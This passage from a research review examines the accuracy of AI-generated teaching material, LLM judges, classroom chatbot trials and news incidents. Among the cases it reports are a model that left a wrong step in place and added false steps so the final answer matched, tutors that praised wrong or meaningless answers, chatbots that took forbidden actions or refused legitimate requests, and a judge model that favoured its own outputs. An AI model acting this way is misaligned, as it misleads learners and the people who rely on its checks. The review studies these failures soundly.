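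Even GPT-4-Turbo's 70% accuracy may have little to do with detecting errors. It wrote the sound message in 48 of the 80 pairs and none of the faulty ones. Across the whole study, it chose its own messages over other models' about 76% of the time. A judge that favored its own messages at that rate and guessed on the other 32 pairs would be right about 66% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 70%. This preference was not necessarily unfair, because GPT-4-Turbo's messages may well have been better. But the test cannot show whether it would catch an error in its own writing, because none of the faulty messages were its own.

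When the researchers swapped the order of two messages, GPT-4-Turbo's verdict changed in 29% of comparisons. An easy precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a verdict only if it stays the same. The two weaker judges tended to favour messages that broke the word limit.

Checking a message in a separate step from writing it seems to help, at least for capable models. In another test, models had to list which study skills a message supported, such as keeping track of time. GPT-4-Turbo matched human experts on 93% of labels when it read finished messages in a separate step, but on only 83% when it labelled its own message while writing it. Gemini-Pro improved from 79% to 85% with the separate step, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve. The models were identifying what a message covered, so the gain may not carry over to checking facts.

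DeanLLM, the later system that reviews feedback before students see it, used newer models. Three researchers scored 200 pieces of generated feedback on 16 points covering content, usefulness and hallucination. With prompting alone, the models' scores for content quality matched the researchers' only to a limited extent. Qian and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 100 of the scored examples, and it reached 79.8% accuracy against the human scores, with a kappa of 0.69. The three researchers had reached a kappa of 0.64 with one another in a first round of scoring, so the trained model may be close to the highest agreement possible with these human scores.

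They also report that reasoning models were particularly good at detecting hallucinations. This finding is partly circular because, when looking for hallucinations, the human scorers could consult labels from o3 and o3-pro, two reasoning models that the study also tested as reviewers. The scorers made the final decisions, but if they deferred to those labels even occasionally, the models were partly scored against their own answers. Anyone who builds a test set for an automated check should have people label it without AI help.

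### Finding errors in mathematics

Mathematics should suit automated checking, because each step is right or wrong. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models worked solutions that contained a mistake and asked them to find the first wrong step. The table shows results for GPT-4o and Google's LearnLM 1.5 Pro.

| What the model had | GPT-4o, school problems | LearnLM, school problems | GPT-4o, harder problems | LearnLM, harder problems |
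|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem and the faulty solution | 54% | 55% | 39% | 43% |
| A correct solution as well | 64% | 64% | 44% | 50% |
| A corrected version of the faulty solution | 65% | 64% | 49% | 51% |

Choosing a step at random would succeed 18% of the time on the school problems and 10% on the harder ones. These models date from 2024, and their scores are out of date because models have since become far better at mathematics.

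The findings about how the models failed are more likely to remain useful. A model's ability to solve a problem had little bearing on whether it found the mistake in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved both sets of problems well but was among the worst at locating errors. When asked to correct a faulty solution, it often left the first wrong step in place and added false steps later so that the final answer came out right. An answer key produced this way would pass a check of final answers alone, but a pupil who followed the working would learn the mistake.

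A provider should therefore choose a checking model by how well it checks solutions, not by its scores for solving problems. To test this, the provider can take 50 correct worked solutions, plant one error in half of them, and count how many errors the model finds and how many correct solutions it wrongly rejects. Giving the model a trusted solution to compare against is also worthwhile, since this helped most of the models tested.

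### Using software to decide what people read

An automated check that isn't good enough to replace a reviewer can still narrow down what the reviewer reads. In the earlier hypothetical module, two of the 200 statements are wrong, and each uncaught error leads to 2,500 pupil exposures. Suppose a check flags 80% of the wrong statements and 20% of the right ones, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors reads only the flagged statements.

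| Review | Statements read | Time | Expected errors left | Exposures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 200 | 6 h 40 min | 0.8 | 3,000 |
| Reviewer reads flagged statements | about 41 | about 1 h 20 min | 1.04 | 2,400 |

The reviewer would get 80% of the benefit in about a fifth of the time. She could spend the time she saves on a second module or on a closer reading of the advice that trainees are most likely to follow.

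The calculation assumes that the reviewer stays just as alert. But only about one flag in 26 would mark a real error, and a person who dismisses 25 false flags in a row may dismiss the real error too. A statement-by-statement check also cannot detect omissions or a bias that appears only across many scenarios. Nobody has tested this arrangement on training modules, and the 80% figures are assumptions, not results from any of the systems above.

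### Expert-reviewed and clinician-written cases

Expert-reviewed AI material can be popular with students. In a study of virtual cardiology patients, Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 131 fifth-year medical students in Greece to one of two interactive cases about a patient with a heart attack. Five people, ranging from a medical student to two professors, wrote one case. GPT-5 wrote the other, and the same two professors reviewed it in two rounds. They could change the text only by prompting the model to revise it. Students did not know that AI had written one of the cases.

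| Average rating (1 to 5) | GPT-5 case, expert-reviewed | Clinician-written case |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and validity | 4.11 | 3.81 |
| Mental effort | 3.03 | 3.67 |
| Learning, as judged by students | 3.86 | 3.64 |
| Engagement and satisfaction | 4.28 | 4.16 |

The differences in realism and mental effort were statistically significant. The difference in learning was borderline, and the difference in engagement could be due to chance. The team later estimated that the GPT-5 case took half a day to make and the clinicians' case took a weekend day and two afternoons.

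The trial shows that reviewed AI material can be acceptable to students, but it provides little evidence about accuracy because no independent expert checked either finished case for clinical errors. Student ratings cannot replace such a check. The GPT-5 case may have required less mental effort because it was clearer or simply because it was easier. The clinicians' case included heart traces, angiograms and ultrasound images, while the GPT-5 case relied on illustrations, a chest X-ray and monitor readings. With only one case of each kind, these or other differences between the cases could explain all the results.

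The trial also does not measure the effect of expert review, because no group of students used GPT-5's unreviewed draft. In a better design, independent experts would read the draft, the reviewed version and the clinicians' case, unlabelled and in random order, and count the errors in each.

### Tested and untested review steps

Each step in this table has at least one comparison behind it, though none of the comparisons involved a reviewer checking a training module.

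| Step | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a judgement before reading the AI's advice | Reading the advice first | 53.5% right against 37.3% when advice was misleading | Half the advice was misleading |
| Go through the text again with a list of error types | An unaided first reading | Eight of ten specialists reported invented citation details, against one | No group reread without a list |
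| Have the model check finished text in a separate step | Labelling its own text while writing | 93% of labels correct against 83% (GPT-4-Turbo) | Did not test factual accuracy |
| Add teachers' reasons and examples to the checker's prompt | The original prompt | 27% exact agreement against 19% | Same questions used to improve and to test it |
| Give the checker a correct solution | The problem and faulty solution alone | 64% of first errors found against 54% (GPT-4o, school problems) | Models from 2024 |

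Vicente and Matute's experiments add general warnings about AI error, which probably reduced the mistakes people kept making after the AI was switched off. Judging first has the strongest evidence in the table, because it is the only step that researchers tested by randomly assigning people. Reviewers could easily adapt it by answering each quiz question before looking at the generated key, or by writing down why a pupil in a scenario went wrong before reading the module's explanation.

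Other recommendations have not been tested. Yan proposes a longer routine for teacher education, in which trainees record a plan and a reason, read the AI's advice, list the evidence for and against it, and justify any change of mind. The experiment tested only the order of judgement and advice, so it did not show whether the written justification adds protection or just more work. In *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues advise keeping expert teachers involved both when a tool is designed and when it generates content. They also say that adding the teachers' findings to Aila's own prompt improved its quizzes, but give no figures. In the 2024 paper, Oak was still only planning to have a second AI agent revise lessons before teachers see them and point out parts to check carefully.

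The same goes for several precautions suggested earlier, including choosing a second reviewer with different training and asking reviewers to cite a source for each substantive change. They take little extra work and are based on how errors get past review, but nobody has measured how many errors they catch. A provider with ten reviewers could test a precaution on its own material by planting the same 20 errors in a module and asking only half the reviewers to use it. It could then compare how many errors each group finds and how many sound passages each group wrongly changes.

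## Evidence from classrooms and deployed tools

Most tests of reviewers use material that researchers prepared. Records of real lessons and conversations show which errors occur naturally. In the four studies below, the share of outputs with an error ranges from 0.1% to more than 50%, largely because the studies counted different things. Two randomised trials have also measured the effects of teachers using AI to prepare lessons.

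### Chatbots that educators built on a training course

For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that university and college teachers had built during a nine-week online course about AI in education. The teachers used Playlab, a website where a teacher writes instructions in ordinary language and can attach files such as a syllabus. They released 35 of the chatbots to the intended users, mostly students, who had 900 conversations with them. When the researchers exported the data, most of the chatbots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but the earliest conversations date from February 2025 and may have used older models.

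The researchers sorted failures into 29 codes. A conversation can have several of them.

| Category | Codes | Codes found in more than 10% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (7) | Incorrect content; incomplete content; self-contradiction; ignoring supplied material; doing something the instructions forbid; drifting off task; refusing a legitimate request | Forbidden action (16.6%), incorrect content (10.1%) |
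| Workflow (9) | Skipped step; no introduction; several questions at once; student's question unanswered; chatbot's own question dropped; broken output; repetition; wrong language or format; student leaves early | Skipped step (53.8%), no introduction (33.4%), several questions at once (21.1%) |
| Diagnostic (6) | Not asking what the student knows; wrong level; missing a student's error; marking a right answer wrong; ignoring confusion; misreading the request | None |
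| Pedagogical (7) | Answer given too early; too many guiding questions; too much content at once; unsuitable method; student does little thinking; poor feedback; no change after a correction | Too much content at once (27.1%) |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. For example, an educator's instructions might require the chatbot to check what a student already knows and finish with a summary, and the chatbot does neither. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of each reply would miss these omissions. To find them, she would have to compare the whole conversation with the instructions. The 53.8% figure may overstate the problem, because 28% of conversations had only one exchange, and a chatbot cannot summarise a session after the student has left.

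The code for incorrect content covers false, invented or miscalculated statements and wrongly graded answers. Omissions, contradictions and student errors that the chatbot missed have separate codes, so the share of conversations that could have misled a student is probably higher than 10.1%.

These percentages also depend heavily on a few popular chatbots, since five of the 35 account for 56% of the conversations. A physics tutor gave answers too early in about 61 of its 113 conversations (54%). This happened about 77 times across all 900 conversations, so that one chatbot produced around four-fifths of the cases. An educator who builds a chatbot should therefore not expect it to fail at the average rate.

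Many of the educators probably tested their chatbots only briefly. Their median conversation with their own chatbots lasted 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for end users.

### How reliable the labels are

An LLM judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled most of the 900 conversations, and nobody read all of them. Two of the researchers first labelled 45 independently, reaching a kappa of 0.71. They then settled their disagreements, refined the definitions and wrote the judge's prompt, with ten other conversations as examples. Before labelling the rest, the judge reached a kappa of 0.85 on the original 45 against the researchers' agreed labels.

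This is good agreement, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge detects incorrect content. The kappa pools 1,305 decisions (45 conversations × 29 codes). If the 45 conversations were typical, only four or five contained incorrect content, which is too few to show how often the judge misses it. The researchers had also refined the definitions using the same 45 conversations, which may have made the test a little easier.

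The possible effect of the judge's mistakes follows from a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 60% of the conversations with incorrect content and 2% of the others, the true share would be (10.1 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 14%. If it flags 90% and 5% instead, the true share would be 6%. These rates are hypothetical, but an expert could estimate the real ones by reading perhaps 100 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations.

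### An added prompt that reduced failures

Liu and colleagues then tried to prevent the six commonest failures without changing the educators' instructions. Their software adds three things to a chatbot:

- a short introduction at the start of the conversation
- a list, which the model draws up from the educator's instructions, of what the student has to do
- six extra instructions that accompany every reply, such as to ask for only one thing at a time and to admit uncertainty when evidence is lacking.

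They recruited 200 US college students through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of the ten most-used chatbots, either in its original form or with the additions. Each student acted as the chatbot's intended user for at least three minutes. The same LLM judge labelled the conversations.

| Failure | Original chatbots | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
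| Skipped step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Too much content at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Forbidden action | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| No introduction | 6.9% | 0.9% |

The average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.406 to 0.489, or 65.2%. Nearly two-thirds of that reduction came from fewer cases of the two kinds of overload, and less than a tenth from fewer cases of incorrect content. Skipped steps, the most common failure, fell by only about a quarter.

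The drop in incorrect content is still large in relative terms and statistically significant. Some of it may have occurred because the additions encouraged shorter replies, which contain fewer claims that could be false. Four of the ten chatbots answered questions about a syllabus, but the published version of the software gave the model only the names of attached files and told it to say what it could not confirm. A chatbot that declines to give a due date makes no factual error, but it also doesn't answer the student's question.

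Answers given too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. Liu and colleagues treat the increase as a side effect of asking fewer guiding questions, though with 100 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. They did not measure what the students learned.

### A mathematics tutor under human supervision

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the LearnLM trial, held in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, with 17 qualified teachers as tutors. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the software opened a chat. In some chats the tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM drafted them and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

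The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unedited. Most edits had nothing to do with errors, so this figure does not measure accuracy. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%), typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, and many of these only removed an emoji.

The five factual errors amount to 0.1% of the drafts, but that figure is probably too low. After the trial, the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so errors they missed in approved drafts were not counted. If one in 200 approved drafts contained such an error, there would be about 13 more errors, and the rate would be 0.5%.

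The error rate also depends heavily on how an error is defined. A third of the edits (33.6%, or about 311 drafts) improved "factual or contextual clarity". In one, the tutor replaced a vague question about subtracting 0 from 20 with "So how many students are in the class?" The auditors of the Munich statistics feedback counted anything that might confuse a beginner as an error. If all 311 edits met that standard, the rate would be 8.6%, close to the 7% the auditors found.

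Pupils did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with a tutor alone. They answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after chatting with LearnLM, 60.7% after chatting with a tutor and 56.2% after reading a pre-written hint. The 5.5-percentage-point advantage over tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The trial did not test LearnLM without supervision.

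Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the drafts, such as asking pupils how they had reached an answer. Supervising a good model may therefore be useful practice for trainee teachers, though tutors may also pick up poor methods from a model's drafts.

### Why 0.1% and 10.1% are not comparable

The two figures differ in almost everything that affects an error rate, so they do not show that LearnLM is a hundred times more accurate than the chatbots in EduWild.

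| | LearnLM trial | EduWild |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One drafted message | A whole conversation |
| Length of a reply | One line where possible | Median of 141 words |
| Subject | School mathematics | Writing, arts, science, health care and others |
| What the model had | The question, the pupil's answer, the correct answer and the likely misconception | The educator's instructions, usually with attached files |
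| Who looked for errors | Tutors, among drafts they had changed | An LLM judge, in nearly all conversations |

The difference in units alone explains much of the gap. If 0.14% of messages contain an error (5 out of 3,617) and errors are independent, a conversation with eight messages has a 1.1% chance of containing at least one. That reduces the gap from about 73-fold to about ninefold. Allowing for EduWild's longer replies would narrow it further.

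The other differences are harder to quantify. School mathematics has definite answers, and LearnLM had them in its prompt. The researchers warn that the trial offers little evidence about subjects such as history and literature, which depend more on interpretation. The labelling could widen or narrow the gap, since tutors may miss errors in drafts they approve, and an LLM judge may miss some errors and flag others that aren't there.

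### A voice tutor for beginning programmers

A model with less information did much worse. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) studied 23 German pupils in fifth and sixth grade who were learning Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. The pupils spoke to a Gemini 2.5 Flash voice model from December 2025 that could see their screens. The model had the task description but not the program itself, so it had to identify each pupil's blocks from the screen image.

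The researchers analysed 1,170 of the tutor's spoken replies about the tasks. They judged 63.8% fully correct, 19.1% imprecise or misleading because they left something out, and 17.0% wrong on a central fact. One reply, for instance, told a pupil to look for the "repeat" block among the blue blocks, but that block is orange.

The tutor was worse at noticing pupils' mistakes. It missed the mistake in 61.5% of the 603 replies where there was one to address. Several replies can concern the same uncorrected mistake, so the percentage of distinct mistakes it missed may differ. In one reply, it told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not.

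The researchers had tested the tutor before the lessons. An adult in a quiet room gave it 24 programs, each with one typical error, and described each problem clearly. The results suggest how far such a test can be trusted.

| Tutor's replies | Test with an adult | Lessons with pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a central fact | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| Gave an incorrect instruction | 7.3% | 19.7% |
| Missed an existing mistake | 15.7% | 61.5% |

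The test predicted the rate of central factual errors well but the rate of missed mistakes very badly. Pupils spoke in short phrases, most often just "yes", and interrupted the tutor 220 times. Their microphones also picked up other people. The researchers cannot tell which of these conditions caused the failures. Still, an expert who tries a tool with clear, complete questions will probably overestimate how well it serves beginners, who often cannot say what is wrong.

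The pupils had been told in a video that the tutor could make mistakes, but nine of the 23 said they trusted its answers to always be correct, and only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense. Its voice may have added to their trust, since almost every reply was clear and sounded natural.

The same person taught the lessons, ran the test and did most of the labelling, and the study has no measure of agreement between labellers. The percentages therefore depend a good deal on one person's judgement, though labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in missed mistakes.

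### A law chatbot over five test cycles

The difficulty of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. Alimardani and Jane (2025), in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, built a chatbot called SmartTest for a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. It gave students questions the researchers had written, compared their replies with a model answer and offered hints. Students used it for up to ten minutes in tutorials, over five cycles in late 2023.

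| Cycle | Type of question | Conversations | Conversations with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short problem scenario | 39 | 43.6% |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 53.5% |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 39.5% |
| 4 | Short-answer questions | 26 | 26.9% |
| 5 | Short-answer questions with answers of a few words | 32 | 6.3% |

All five cycles used the same version of GPT-4, from June 2023, so the drop cannot be due to a better model. In the first three cycles, students had to identify the elements of an offence and argue whether the facts proved each one, which gave the chatbot many chances to accept an incomplete answer. In the last two, the chatbot asked a series of narrow questions. The researchers also improved their prompts as they went, so the easier questions may not explain the whole drop.

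They counted feedback as an error if it was incorrect or confusing, or if it failed to correct a student's mistake. Errors included praising a wrong answer before giving the right one. In one case, the chatbot asked how much a guilty plea would reduce a sentence, and a student typed "yay" in response to its earlier praise. The chatbot called this absolutely correct, then gave the answer as 10%.

Both errors in the fifth cycle were the same. The question had two answers, "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". The chatbot rejected just "deterrence" when students gave it first, but accepted it when they gave it after "rehabilitation". The researchers had tried many possible replies in advance, but not that sequence. Because the cycle had only 32 conversations, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

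The rates are high partly because the model is old. Alimardani and Jane later tested six newer models, released between April 2024 and February 2025, on five conversations that GPT-4 had handled badly. Each model wrote the next reply three times, and the researchers scored the replies out of 5. Five of the six models scored higher than GPT-4 on average, with GPT-4o two points higher. University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* describes the newer models as not consistently better, which is true of individual conversations.

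Five conversations are too few to show much about progress. Testing only GPT-4's failures cannot show whether a newer model would fail where GPT-4 succeeded. None of the six is current.

### Pupils of teachers who use AI

The studies discussed so far counted errors in what a chatbot told learners. Trials of lesson preparation usually measure the teacher's time or the pupils' results instead, but readers often treat their findings as evidence about the quality of AI-generated material.

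Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, report a randomised trial in a Turkish chain of private middle and high schools. In one part of the design, some teachers got an AI teaching assistant and the others taught as usual. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the trial included 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students and ran for ten weeks in spring 2025. The assistant was based on GPT-4o, according to Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*. Teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, exercises and exams.

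Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower than other students', which is a small effect. If motivation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the comparison group would be more motivated than one from the AI group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

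Student achievement did not change on average, but achievement and confidence both fell among students of lower-performing teachers, meaning those whose students already had lower marks before the trial. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI writes, while weaker ones use it unchanged.

Errors in the material could have contributed to these results, but there is no evidence that they did. The researchers did not analyse the material or observe lessons. Sungu suggests that motivation fell because generated material lacks the teacher's personal style, which could make even an accurate worksheet dull. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial tested access to this assistant rather than comparing AI with no AI.

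### The trial of Oak's lesson planner

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds education research in England, commissioned a trial of Oak National Academy's lesson planner, Aila, with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools in autumn 2025. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that teachers in the Aila group spent an average of two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, compared with three hours and 19 minutes in the other group. Use of the tool declined over the ten-week trial, and 19% of the Aila group never used it.

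In an earlier EEF trial, ChatGPT users needed 69% of the comparison group's time, against 76% for Aila users in the Aila trial. This difference does not show that ChatGPT is faster, because the comparison group in the ChatGPT trial had to plan without AI, while the one in the Aila trial could use any AI tool except Aila.

In *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*, NFER, the research foundation that ran the trial, lists the aims as measuring preparation time and assessing the quality of the resources. Counting errors was not a stated aim, and neither the time saved nor a quality rating shows how many errors the lessons contained. Oak's automated check on Aila's lessons is a separate project.

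The time saved leaves little room for careful checking. At two minutes a statement, the pace assumed for the hypothetical training module, checking another 25 statements a week would use up all 49 minutes. New teachers and those less confident in their subject knowledge were more likely to save time with Aila, but they are also probably the least able to spot a mistake in its lessons.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that AI saves teachers planning time without reducing lesson quality. Only 20 of the more than 800 papers in its collection had strong causal evidence, and the collection ended in October 2025, before the results of either trial came out. Its conclusion could hold even if the Turkish result is right, since a lesson can look good on paper and still interest pupils less.

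A future trial could test whether errors in the materials affect pupils' results. Researchers would collect a random sample of each teacher's materials, remove any sign of who or what wrote them, and have subject experts count the false statements. If pupils did worse mainly where the materials contained more errors, that would suggest errors were a cause, though weaker teachers might also let more errors through. To separate these explanations, the researchers could randomly choose half of the teachers using AI to have an expert correct their materials before each lesson.

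## Reported incidents, teacher surveys and official rules

Researchers running a trial can pay an expert to correct every worksheet before the lesson, but in ordinary schools it is often unclear whose job that is. News reports of faulty material show who eventually noticed the mistakes, and official rules set out who was responsible for catching them.

### A school planner with misspelt states

In August 2026, Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, gave pupils a planner with a map that labelled Kentucky "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis". The periodic table was distorted and the phases of the moon were unreadable. *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (2026), by the local television station WDRB, reports that a pupil spotted the map on his first day and told his mother, Stacey Morris, who emailed the principal and says she got no reply. On the day the district answered WDRB's questions,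 school administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 and told them to have pupils tear those pages out.

WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* adds that the school designed the planner and the district printed it, for more than $3,000. Most schools in the district used an outside vendor. The designer, the printers and the teachers who handed out the planner could all have caught the errors without any expertise. Probably nobody read the pages, perhaps because each person assumed someone else had.

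The district called it an "isolated incident" and said staff should carefully review and verify material from any source before sharing it with pupils. It did not say who designed the planner or whether anyone would be disciplined.

Neither the school nor the district has confirmed that AI made the pages, though the errors look typical of image generators. In *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use*, Novak (2026) asked four chatbots for a map of the United States. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude drew accurate maps, while Gemini put a state called "Nontana" next to Montana. The school may also have used an older tool, since such mistakes were more common a year or so earlier.

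Teachers spot errors like these immediately when someone asks them to look. At a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, that summer, an instructor had an AI tool draw a map of the world. The auditorium of teachers and principals gasped and laughed at the result, which spelled Mali "Mail" and labelled Egypt "Sopth" (Fortune (2026)). The demonstration could leave teachers expecting AI errors to look ridiculous, but some are less obvious, such as the statistics feedback that confused ordinal and nominal variables.

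### Classwork and quizzes in Houston

The evidence from Houston is weaker. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026) describes a map with misspelt or invented places, a story whose characters changed names, and a picture of animals that did not look quite right. The radio station relies on another, unnamed report and includes no reply from the school district, so it is unclear how many worksheets had errors or who produced them.

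Parents found these errors, but a teacher who read the story once could have noticed the changing names. To check the map, the teacher might have needed an atlas. Jean Burk, an education author interviewed by KTRH, suggests asking the AI to check its own work two or three times. This takes little effort and may catch some slips, but a model that missed an error while writing may miss it again.

KHOU 11 had earlier confirmed that ChatGPT generated the essay portion of at least one "DOL", a short quiz that Houston's school district uses to check what pupils have learned. The use of ChatGPT does not mean the passage was wrong, but a centrally written quiz can reach many classrooms, so it deserves a more careful check than a single teacher's worksheet.

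At a high school in nearby Katy, a survey for algebra pupils included a space for preferred pronouns, contrary to district policy. According to Covering Katy, the school blamed "a change implemented by AI software, and subsequent oversight by the teachers". The teachers were the only check mentioned, and they had missed a line near the top of a short document.

### Minecraft for a lesson on circles

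The best-known example of November 2026 came from research rather than a school's mistake. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes a study by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University and colleagues. Seven middle school mathematics teachers, with 521 pupils between them, used ChatGPT to adapt problems to pupils' interests. For a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, the chatbot suggested Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks.

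No school replied because the suggestion was made in a study, and no school had been found handing it out. The teachers decided what went into their lessons, so they could reject it. They could also have made it work, because players can build rough circles out of blocks and pupils can measure a circle's diameter by counting the blocks across it. Whether the suggestion was an error depends on what the teacher wanted pupils to learn, which an automated fact-check could not determine.

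The teachers spent extra time adapting the chatbot's output, partly because pupils wanted references to a particular game or character rather than to video games in general. Walkington told Aniefuna that there is no simple answer to whether the result is worth the time.

### Invented references in an education plan

The clearest case above classroom level is Education Accord NL, a ten-year plan for schools and colleges in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Its final report, published on 28 August 2025, made 110 "calls to transformation" (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). In September, Radio-Canada revealed that at least 15 of the report's citations referred to sources that do not exist. One was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, according to a CBC report quoted by Price in *Canada* (2025). Some educators suspected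 generative AI, but nobody has shown who or what invented the references.

Karen Goodnough and Anne Burke, both professors of education at Memorial University, led the plan, which took 18 months and cost $755,000. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the professors told CBC they did not know where the errors arose and could "only assume that it happened with government". The new Progressive Conservative government has since suggested the same. If so, even a perfect check by the professors would have missed the errors, because expert review covers only the version the expert read. A training provider that edits a module after review needs to have the changes checked too.

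Bernard Davis, then the education minister, said the false citations had not affected the report's text or recommendations. He also denied that AI could have produced such a document, which he said came from "the hearts and minds" of people who had fought for better education (VOCM (2025)). Paul Dinn, an opposition politician, asked whether the government was only deleting the citations or also checking the passages that relied on them. Checking the passages matters because deleting an invented reference leaves the sentence it supported in place with no evidence.

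Anyone with a library catalogue could have found most of these errors before publication. The government took the report offline after the news broke and hired an outside editing firm to review every reference, The Independent reports. At first, the government was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies (The Independent, *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*). It promised a strict review of AI use after false citations turned up in a second major report, a health workforce plan by the consultancy Deloitte, according to CTV News.

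### Why incidents give no error rate

These cases prove that obvious errors can get past everyone who handles a document. They cannot show how often this happens, because the number of news reports depends on much more than the number of errors:

reported incidents = faulty items × chance that someone notices × chance that it reaches the news

Ten reports could come from 1,000 faulty worksheets if people notice one in ten and one in ten of those makes the news, or from 100,000 if both rates are one in a hundred. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of generated worksheets, which nobody has counted.

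News reports also favour errors that are funny and easy to photograph, such as a misspelt state name. They are less likely to cover a wrong explanation of why pupils struggle with fractions, although that error would probably do more harm in a training module.

A pupil, parents and journalists found most of the errors above. In another case, a reporter for 404 Media found poorly constructed AI-generated lesson plans at Alpha School, a private school network (Texas Public Radio's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026)). These cases don't show that outsiders catch more errors than staff, because when a teacher corrects a worksheet before class, there is nothing to report. The news would look much the same whether staff caught 10% of errors or 99%.

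Official approval does not guarantee accuracy either, whoever writes the material. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Texas Education Agency had to correct roughly 4,200 errors in an elementary school curriculum that the state had approved two years earlier. These included typos, wrong page numbers and 547 images with licensing problems, so the total is a poor measure of factual errors.

### What teachers say about checking

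The large surveys described earlier mostly cover whether teachers use AI and what they use it for. They do not establish what share of teachers check its output or how many minutes they spend on it. Individual teachers say that they are careful. In 2024, a mathematics teacher in North Carolina told Education Week, "You can’t take everything it says without question." In a survey reported in the same article, on how mathematics teaching should respond to AI, 43% of educators wanted pupils to do their work in class with pencil and paper, which is a check on pupils rather than on teaching material.

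Even a direct question would be hard to interpret, because "checking" could mean anything from glancing at the layout to looking up every date. Suppose 80% of teachers truthfully say they check. Half of them read closely and catch 60% of errors, while the other half skim and catch 10%. If each teacher's material has the same number of errors, teachers as a whole catch only 28% of them.

Observed behaviour gives further reason for doubt. Educators in the New York workshops praised unsourced data, and teachers in the Greek marking experiment followed a plainly mistaken score. The tutors who supervised LearnLM did check each draft, but that was their job during those lessons, and teachers who generate quizzes outside working hours have no time set aside for checking them.

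Software could measure teachers' checking more directly than a survey. A 600-word handout takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A teacher who exports it 30 seconds after the model finishes has not read it all on screen, although she may read the printed copy later. A lesson-planning company could publish the share of documents exported this quickly without identifying anyone. Slow exports would prove less, because the teacher may have been doing something else before exporting.

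The research organisation RAND found that 48% of US school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. A district counts as having provided training even if few of its teachers attended, and a session on writing prompts may not cover errors in AI output. The need for training may also have grown faster than its provision. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) reports that teachers' use of AI for planning nearly doubled in one school year. If so, the number of trained users would also have to nearly double to keep the trained share constant.

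### What the rules cover

Few official rules address generated lessons directly, and those that require human involvement rarely define how good it must be.

| Rule | Force | Generated lessons | Generated training for teachers | Standard for a human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law | Not on the list of high-risk uses | Not on the list | Competent, trained overseers, but no detection rate |
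| EU AI Act, disclosure of generated text | Law | Only if published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Same | Review can remove the duty to disclose, with no detection rate |
| UK product safety standards | Advice | Covers the tools that write them | No separate standard | No detection rate |
| UNESCO framework for teachers | Advice | Through teachers' skills | Covers what teachers should learn | None |
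| England's framework for teacher training | Binds training providers | No | Sets what courses must include | No specific check of AI drafts |

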